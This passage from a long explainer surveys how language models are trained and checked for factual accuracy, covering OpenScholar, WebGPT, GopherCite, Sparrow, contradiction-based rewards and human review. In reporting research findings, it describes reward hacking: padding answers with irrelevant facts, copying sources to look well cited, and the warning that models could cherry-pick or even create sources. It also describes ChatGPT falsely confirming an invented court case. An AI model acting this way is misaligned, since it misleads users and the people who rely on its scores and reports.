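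All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Deletion scored best, partly because a shorter answer has less room for faults. The scores also don't measure whether an answer is still useful. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's classy ambience with a source sentence about its overwhelming menu. The new sentence was supported but was about a different subject, and it still counted as a claim kept.

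The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, that human annotators had marked as free of unsupported content. When it used deletion, it removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. The main cause was the checker. Of the 2,584 claims it flagged that the team could match to human annotations, people had marked only 40% as unsupported. The annotators may have missed some faults, but a checker that flags claims this readily will cause many good ones to be damaged or removed. In the one-round formula, this raises b, the chance of breaking something that was right, even though the checker has the evidence.

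### OpenScholar, step by step

OpenScholar combines most of these ideas in a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, tested it against ordinary RAG and against human experts, and removed its parts one at a time. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, although the models date from 2024. The system works in five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The system searches an index of 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of 250 words, and takes the 100 closest matches. It also sends keywords to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and runs a web search limited to academic sites. A reranker scores the results, and the system keeps the best ten passages for questions that need several papers, with at most three from any one paper.
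2. **Draft.** The model answers from these passages and cites them.
3. **Feedback.** The model writes up to three sentences suggesting improvements. For example, it might note that the draft covers results on only one kind of task. If something is missing, it also writes a new search query.
4. **Revision.** The model deals with the suggestions one at a time. If a suggestion includes a query, the system searches again and adds the new passages before the model rewrites the answer.
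5. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the passages it has.

The model runs a new search when it detects a gap in its own draft. If it doesn't flag a claim as doubtful, it won't search for better evidence.

People take no part in these steps. Experts wrote the test questions, marking criteria and reference answers, and later compared the system's answers with human ones, but the system never received their judgments while answering. The team also trained its own version of Llama 3.1 8B for the system. The training data combined existing data with answers and feedback that Llama 3.1 70B had produced by running the same five steps.

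### What each part of OpenScholar adds

The main test has 100 computer science questions. Experts listed what a good answer to each should contain, and a version of GPT-4o marked the answers against the list. Those marks make up 60% of the correctness score. The other 40% covers length, expertise, citations and the use of excerpts, so the score measures presentation as well as truth. Citation F1 again combines citation precision and recall.

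| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary RAG | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0 | $0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary RAG | 46.7 | 26.1 | $0.0001 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2, an earlier system using GPT-4o | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

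Ordinary RAG accounts for 7.4 of the 12.7 points GPT-4o gained on correctness. The rest of OpenScholar added the other 5.3 points and multiplied the cost by five. These prices are from 2024, but extra drafts and searches still add to the cost of an answer. The headline results in *Nature* agree with the table. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar leads GPT-4o by 6.1 points and PaperQA2 by 5.5, which are the margins of the 8B version.

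The extra steps helped less with simpler questions. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no medical questions that a single paper can answer, GPT-4o scored 75.1% with ordinary RAG and 74.8% with OpenScholar.

Asai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These ablation results come from the 2024 preprint and are based on the same 100 questions.

| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 | 8B model: correctness | 8B model: citation F1 |
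|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| Without the special training | – | – | 49.4 | 42.3 |

Feedback added 2.6 points to GPT-4o's correctness and 8.5 to its citation F1. It barely changed the 8B model's correctness and slightly worsened its citations. Removing reranking hurt both versions far more than removing feedback did. Without reranking, GPT-4o scored 52.4 on correctness, the same as with ordinary RAG. It still had feedback, further searches and a citation check, so revision evidently couldn't make up for poorly chosen passages.

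Asai and colleagues suggest that feedback is more useful to stronger models. Another possible explanation is that the 8B model was trained on answers that had already been through the feedback loop, so its first drafts may have included many of the improvements. The team hoped for this effect because it would save money by making the loop unnecessary. Testing feedback on an 8B model without the special training would help separate the two explanations, but the preprint's ablations don't include that test. With only 100 questions, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

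The ablation also leaves unclear whether the 2.6 points came from rewriting, the new evidence or both, because without feedback the model doesn't run the searches that feedback triggers. Extra evidence can even do harm. Llama 3.1 8B without the special training gave less correct answers and worse citations when it received more than ten passages. The specially trained version continued to do well with up to 20.

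Revision also made some answers worse. While preparing the training data, the team had Llama 3.1 70B compare each first draft with the final version. It preferred the first draft about 20% of the time, because repeated revision had changed too much or added repetition. The same model had written and revised the answers, so the figure is only a rough guide. The team trained on whichever version the model preferred, but the running system always gives the user the final version. If the model's judgments are reliable, the system could guard against this with little extra computation by comparing the two versions before answering.

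### Invented papers and unsupported citations

Retrieval made the largest difference to whether the cited papers existed. When GPT-4o listed sources from memory, 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine didn't exist. The figures were 92.1% and 97.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and zero in both fields for OpenScholar's 8B version, which uses retrieval.

The comparison slightly favors OpenScholar, because the system cites passages it has already retrieved and so has little opportunity to invent a paper. A real paper can still fail to support the claim beside it, and the 8B version's citation F1 was only 47.9. Asai and colleagues think their scoring was too strict, since it judged each sentence separately and the supporting citation was often in the next sentence. Newer systems that search the web invent far fewer sources than GPT-4o did from memory, but deep research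 systems still make up some web addresses.

### How OpenScholar compared with experts

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models. A group of 16 experts, including the same 12, then compared these answers with the systems' answers. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

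| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

OpenScholar's main advantage was that it covered more material, but its answers were also much longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths from the published study of 1,447 and 706 words for OpenScholar's two versions, compared with 424 for the experts. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference, though. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its answers to about 333 words, the judges preferred these or called a tie 75% of the time, almost the same as the 76.8% for the full-length answers.

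The experts may still have missed errors. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have paid more attention to the writing than to the facts. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The experts also noted that OpenScholar sometimes cited outdated or less important papers, even in answers they preferred to those written by other experts.

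The system has since changed. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the work led to the report-writing feature in Asta, the institute's research assistant. Ai2 is also developing DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

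## What happens when a model that searches is trained on feedback?

OpenScholar's small model learned by imitating examples. Other developers score a searching model's answers and train the model to get higher scores. This makes the model better at finding evidence and at writing answers that the evidence appears to support. Whether the answers also become more accurate depends on what the score measures. In three early systems, people judged each answer alongside its sources. Newer methods often use another model to judge the answer by comparing it with retrieved documents.

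### WebGPT: learning to browse

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions, and responded with one command. It could search Bing, click a link, find words on a page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the saved passages.

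GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so people demonstrated them by using the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model learned to imitate these demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, taking around ten minutes per pair, and the team trained a reward model on most of these comparisons.

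The final system used the reward model only to choose among answers. For each question, the largest model browsed and wrote an answer 64 times, and the system returned the answer with the highest score. Raters preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Combining reinforcement learning with choosing among answers was hardly better than choosing alone.

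Choosing the best of many answers also makes the reward model's mistakes more likely to affect the result. If 5% of answers are excellent, a set of 64 will contain at least one of them 96% of the time. But if 1% contain a persuasive error that the reward model scores above everything else, 47% of sets will include such an answer, and the system will choose it.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred WebGPT's answers, with the citations removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These results were better than GPT-3's but worse than people's.

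WebGPT's failures often stemmed from the question itself. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it drew on an unreliable site and replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues wrote sceptical, neutral and believing versions of questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The believing versions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to produce more inaccurate answers, although the test was too small to be conclusive.

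### GopherCite: one claim, one quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite gave raters less to check. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The system sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model drafts answers from the pages that come back. Each answer consists of a claim, a page title and a quotation. As the model writes the quotation, the software permits only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't invent a quotation.

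Raters judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, meaning that it was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. The team kept only raters whose preferences matched its own on at least 85% of a set of test items. It trained a reward model on 33,242 of their comparisons and used it to pick the best of many drafts.

On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of the reference answers people put together. Each GopherCite answer was the best of 64 drafts, and the first drafts alone would have scored 50.4%. On 121 ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations, the best version scored 67%.

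GopherCite can also abstain, returning "I don't know" when its best draft's reward score falls below a chosen threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% on the short questions and 80% on ELI5. The reward score was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Developers can change the threshold without retraining, setting it higher for medical questions than for trivia.

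### Sparrow: separate scores for preference and rules

Later in 2022, DeepMind built Sparrow, which extended this approach to conversation and was based on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not offering financial advice. Raters gave two kinds of judgment. In one task, they chose the best of several replies, which were shown with any retrieved evidence. In the other, they were given one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had.

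Asking about one rule at a time made the judgments more consistent. When two people judged whether a conversation broke any specific rule, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general. A model trained to detect broken rules was also more accurate when it checked each rule separately.

Sparrow drafts eight replies, four from memory and four using search results, and combines the two kinds of judgment to choose one:

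$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{\bar{a}}} \times (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n}$$

Here a is the reply's predicted preference score, ā is the average preference score, and each r is the predicted chance that the reply follows one of the n rules. The second factor is an average over the rules, so one serious breach lowers it only slightly. If a reply has a 90% chance of breaking one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the others, the second factor is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. If that reply's preference score is also one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66, which is higher than the 0.50 for a reply that has an average preference score and breaks no rules. The system also used both kinds of judgment in reinforcement learning, where the reward again averaged over the rules.

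When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made replies more popular but led the model to break more rules, so the separate rule score was necessary.

Sparrow did not improve on the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, and many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules. Search also contributed, because Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical advice it shouldn't have given. The evidence made these replies look better supported, but it also helped them break the rule.

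### What checking a quotation can and can't tell a rater

Showing sources lets more people judge a model's answers, because they can check claims against a short text instead of needing to know the subject. Someone who knows nothing about medicine but reads carefully can, for example, check whether a quoted leaflet gives week 30 of pregnancy as the limit for taking ibuprofen safely. Nakano and colleagues asked the raters who compared answers for the reward model to judge whether a reliable source or common knowledge backed each claim. The raters didn't have to do their own research. Even with this simpler task, pairs of raters agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

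The careful reader would still approve the outdated limit, because the leaflet does give it. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

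Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. The format made it difficult to give a better answer, since it's hard to find a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Menick and colleagues point out that many true claims are similarly hard to support with a short quotation. For example, supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require a list of every president's occupation, which is too long to quote.

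A quotation can also be accurate but one-sided. GopherCite's reward model was given only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the page, to match what raters saw. A warning in the next paragraph, like the notice after the leaflet's 30-week limit, would therefore not have affected the score. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the overall evidence. They expect the problem to grow with more capable models. They also note that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create the source it needed, though WebGPT could only search and follow links.

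Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, with one model arguing for a claim and another looking for evidence against it, but neither tested this. The two DeepMind teams also did not address the reliability of sources. GopherCite used whatever Google returned, and Sparrow read a single fragment of up to 500 characters at a time, so it could not weigh one source against another.

### Letting documents decide the reward

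Training by reinforcement learning can require scores for hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people can check with care. In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, described a way to do it automatically. Their model doesn't search when it answers. The search takes place in the scoring, so the model learns from documents it never sees. The method has five steps:

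1. **Collecting questions.** The team took real requests to OpenAI models from a public collection and kept those whose answers contained facts that someone could check.
2. **Saving evidence.** For each request, it searched Google for the text of a reference answer and saved up to ten pages. It dropped requests with fewer than three.
3. **Retrieving passages.** During training, the model writes several answers to the same request. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
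4. **Checking.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions. The answer scores 1 if the checker finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. **Updating.** Training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The update depends on how the answers in a group compare. The method subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are free of contradictions, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight contain a contradiction, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the reward for that request.

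The team compared this reward with several alternatives. One was VeriScore, a graded reward that splits an answer into claims and scores the share that the evidence supports. Another was a model's rating of the answer's general quality. The team also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), training the model on pairs of answers in which one had a higher VeriScore. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of false claims in long answers, and the next two show the percentage of wrong answers when the model could reply "I don't know". WildHallucination covers many kinds of subject. AlpacaEval compares the quality of replies to general requests, and the last column averages ten skill tests, including AlpacaEval, maths and programming.

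| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality rating | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

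The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and left other skills almost unchanged. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. When the team corrected a factual error in one answer, the model that rated quality raised the answer's score by only 0.1 out of 10. Human raters similarly tended to notice presentation more than facts.

The biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly by losing false ones. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. But more than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong, so this training does not replace giving the model sources when it answers.

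### Why all or nothing is harder to game

Suppose an answer has eight true claims and two false ones. A graded reward gives it 80%. The model could raise this to 90% by adding ten obvious truths, but the answer would be worse and still contain both errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the padded answer still scores 0, and the model can score 1 only by correcting the errors or leaving them out.

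Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in practice. The model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer text and added true but irrelevant facts, which probably explains its 12.5-point fall on AlpacaEval. When they used a different graded reward, in which the checker rated accuracy from 0 to 10, the model adopted whatever style the checker tended to rate highly.

Making a graded score binary isn't enough. Quality still suffered when the team gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. The advantage seems to come from judging the whole answer and tolerating no errors.

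A model can also exploit this rule by writing less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, but an answer with 30 claims only 21% of the time. An answer with no claims always passes. With a weak drift penalty, the model did start to write short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty stopped this. The method therefore needs the penalty, and developers have to find the right strength by checking how it changes the answers.

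The checker also looks for contradictions rather than support, so a claim passes if none of the retrieved passages mentions it. If the saved pages are out of date, the reward can penalize correct answers. With only the old leaflet on file, an answer giving the current 20-week limit for ibuprofen would score 0.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Reasoning models usually learn from rewards for correct final answers, and this may make them less reliable on facts. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason. R1 was much better at maths, but it answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for V3. On a test that asks which of two answers is factually correct, R1's accuracy was 51.8% and V3's was 70.6%. Li and Ng examined 200 questions from this second test that V3 got right and R1 got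 wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an exception to this pattern. In the same tests, it did better than GPT-4o on all three sets of factual questions. Training a model to reason doesn't have to make it less accurate, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show how it avoided the problem.

Li and Ng point out that a model that rarely reaches the right answer scores 0 on nearly every attempt, so training gets little signal. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, training does not discourage that answer. Their remedy, published in May 2025, adds a score for each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence scores 1 if the supplied Wikipedia text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 if the text does neither. The reward is the score for the final answer, 1 or 0, plus the average of the sentence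 scores.

For example, suppose the final answer is right and the reasoning has ten sentences. If the text supports four of them, contradicts two and is neutral on the other four, the reward is 1 + (4 − 2)/10 = 1.2. The method also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences, so that false sentences become less likely and true ones more likely, regardless of how well the answer did as a whole.

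After this training, the small model Qwen2.5 7B gave truthful answers to 58.4% of TruthfulQA's questions, up from 38.2%. Its score on GSM8K's maths problems rose from 65.2% to 89.5%, but the training included 8,000 maths problems, so the sentence scores can't explain the whole gain. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for final answers did worse on both maths and facts.

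This graded reward and the all-or-nothing reward are used on different kinds of tasks, so the case for one doesn't necessarily count against the other. Li and Ng's questions have short, known answers, so adding true sentences to the reasoning can't fully make up for a wrong answer. Their trained model's responses were also no longer than those of the model rewarded for answers alone. Open-ended requests have no known answer to score against. No one has yet compared the two rewards on the same questions.

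### DR Tulu and rubrics that change during training

A research report can contain no false claims and still miss the point. Scoring one takes a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), from Ai2 and several universities, trained a small model called DR Tulu to write such reports, and had a language model write the rubrics. The project began in 2025, and the results here are from the version published at a machine learning conference in 2026.

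The model first imitated 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering. Reinforcement learning followed, on about 9,000 open-ended questions. For most of them, the system searched the web and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote an initial rubric. Another model then judged how well each report met each criterion, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The report's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

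where j is the judge's mark on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give a weight of 2 for the 20-week limit, 1 for naming the regulators, 1 for suggesting paracetamol and −1 for copying long passages. A report that meets the first and third criteria fully and the second halfway, but also copies, scores (2 + 0.5 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0.63. Without the copying it would score 0.88.

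The rubric changes during training because the model could learn to exploit a fixed one. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several new reports on the same question, along with the searches behind them, and adds criteria. Some reward useful information that only certain reports contain. Others penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look precise. Sparrow also learned to copy its sources in 2022, and its developers could only suggest adding a rule against it later.

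The system then removes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same mark, and keeps those on which they differ most. This saves effort, because the model can't learn which report is better from a mark they all share. It also means that if every report omits an important warning, the system will drop any new criterion that requires it until at least one report includes it.

DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four tests that require long answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deep research system scored 64.9 and GPT-5 with search scored 65.8, although some of these scores come from runs on only 100 questions or from published rankings. On one of the tests, DR Tulu cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

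The changing rubrics explain only part of this. Removing them lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. In a shorter experiment that used only fixed rubrics, the model scored 54.7 before training, 54.8 after training with a single general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written from a model's memory, and 56.7 with rubrics written after a web search. Replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, lowered the score by only 1.3 points after 1,000 steps, so the benefit doesn't depend on a judge that is much stronger than the model in training. A judge with search results and several reports to compare has an advantage over a model writing a single report.

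### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' results support this. On PopQA, the questions about obscure subjects, their training cut wrong answers from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. The trained model is worse on accuracy alone, but if right answers earn a point and wrong answers lose one, its average score rises from −0.51 to −0.09. Always abstaining would score 0, so by that standard the trained model still guesses too much. On GPQA's science questions, the same scoring raises its average from −0.01 to 0.16.

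The model had mostly learned to decline questions it would have got wrong. When the team told it to guess anyway, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge behind the answers it now withheld.

It is hard to decide how much to reward abstention. Chen and colleagues give "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer, so the reward alone never favours answering, even when the model is certain. Kalai and colleagues propose a stated penalty for errors and still reward a right answer more than an abstention. Chen and colleagues' method has to rely on the drift penalty to keep the model answering. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, wrongly 40% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. In ideal training with a weak drift penalty, the wrong answers disappear and the ratio of right answers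 to abstentions stays at five to one, so the model is right 83% of the time and abstains 17% of the time. If it started with 2% right, 93% wrong and 5% abstaining, it would end up abstaining 71% of the time.

This only works if the original model sometimes abstains, because training can't reinforce a response that the model never gives. If the penalty is too weak, the model can drift towards abstaining on everything, because nothing in the reward itself prevents it. ERA's training examples guard against this by favouring abstention only when neither the model's memory nor the retrieved passages contain the answer.

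Changing the tests won't fix every kind of error, either. A model that has learned the old limit for ibuprofen may be confident and wrong, and a penalty for guessing deters only answers in which the model has low confidence. Similarly, GopherCite's threshold filters out answers that raters would probably reject, but an answer with a persuasive quotation from a bad source can still score well. Li and Ng's results also suggest that rewarding only final answers can harm the reasoning, and a better score for abstention wouldn't fix that.

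### The work left for people

With automatic rewards, people no longer score individual answers, but someone still has to decide which sources count. Nakano and colleagues wrote instructions on how far to trust different kinds of site, though they didn't expect everyone to agree with those instructions. Chen and colleagues left the choice largely to Google. They searched for the text of an existing answer, so the pages they saved may tend to agree with that answer even where it is wrong. For medical questions, a person could instead specify current pages from regulators and set a date for replacing them.

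People also still define what a good report contains. Language models wrote most of DR Tulu's training rubrics, but people wrote or checked the rubrics used to test whether the training had worked. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training didn't always bring better results on these tests. They also worked with medical experts on a harder test of 47 questions about gene variants that cause rare diseases. DR Tulu's use of evidence was competitive there, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search recovered more of the facts the experts had listed.

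The automatic checker also needs to be checked. In the repair experiments described earlier, it flagged many claims that people had accepted. With an all-or-nothing reward, a checker that wrongly objects to just 2% of true claims will give an answer with ten true claims a score of 0 about 18% of the time, and one with 30 about 45% of the time. Training would then discourage long answers, even if they were accurate. To find out how often the checker is wrong, people have to read a sample of its verdicts, including the answers it passed, and consult sources beyond the documents it was given.

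## Does a human reviewer catch what the system misses?

Human reviewers catch some of the system's mistakes, but they also approve wrong answers and can make good ones worse. In some systems, a reviewer must approve every answer before it goes out, as the pharmacist did with the ibuprofen answer. Some reviewers can only accept or reject a draft, while others can correct it, which is quicker but lets them add new mistakes. Reading every answer is expensive, so some systems send a person only the cases that a model or a rule flags, which may leave out answers that are confidently wrong. Other systems release answers immediately, and someone reads a sample later. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but it can't help a person who has already acted on a bad answer.

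### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what helps people check a claim. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from them, or both. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

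The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. The third and fourth columns split the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right verdict.

| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
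| Explanations for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |

On average, the explanation helped people as much as the passages did and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly improve results, and people spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages. Showing arguments for both sides largely removed the excessive trust, but people then lost much of the benefit of a correct explanation.

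People who read GPT-3.5's explanations were slightly less accurate than if they had copied its verdicts, which were right 78% of the time. They overturned 13% of the right verdicts and corrected 35% of the wrong ones. The one-round formula for revision also applies here, with the explanation as the draft and the person as the reviser, and gives an accuracy of 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35, or about 76%. Si and colleagues measured an average of 74%. To match GPT-3.5's accuracy, people would have had to correct about 46% of the wrong verdicts.

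Many people told the researchers that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

The model and the reviewer also tended to fail on the same claims. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained all the necessary evidence, compared with 67.6% when some was missing. People were also less accurate when evidence was missing. A reviewer therefore needs some source of knowledge that the system didn't have. A pharmacist who saw only the leaflet's passage about week 30, for example, might have approved the first ibuprofen draft.

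### Do experts do better?

Experts have that knowledge, but they also tend to accept automated advice too readily, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

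Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still often misled even the very experienced group. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves rather than using a real product, and 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

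*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, giving reasons for the advice doesn't reliably prevent this and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation, much as it did for the crowdworkers.

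Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use the usual references, and a randomly chosen group could also use a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, and others may not have asked the right questions.

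Later results are a little better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites work suggesting that physicians benefit more if they first learn how to use AI.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were stronger than the AI and to lower performance when the AI was stronger. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving or rejecting an answer does.

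Those experiments predate current models, which outperform people on many more tasks. A reviewer who improved an older model's results may therefore worsen its successor's, for the same reason that a revision step can. Reviewers can still be useful, because the average in those experiments includes many people who had no information that the AI lacked.

### Reviews that nobody carried out

The people in these experiments at least looked at the answers, but at work people sometimes sign off without checking. In the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and got six court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. A colleague then signed the filing without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and in 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

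Large firms have published invented material too. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported that a publication about AI from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes AI-text detection software, warned at the time that invented citations were becoming more common.

These examples can't show how often review fails, because properly checked filings don't make the news. But they involve one of the easiest faults to catch, since anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer, and a reviewer who hasn't checked that the case exists is unlikely to have done that.

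### A physician checks the system

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) tested an arrangement in which the system gathers information and a physician makes the decision. Google built the system, guardrailed AMIE, on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews the patient by text but isn't supposed to give a diagnosis or personal advice. A separate step screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.

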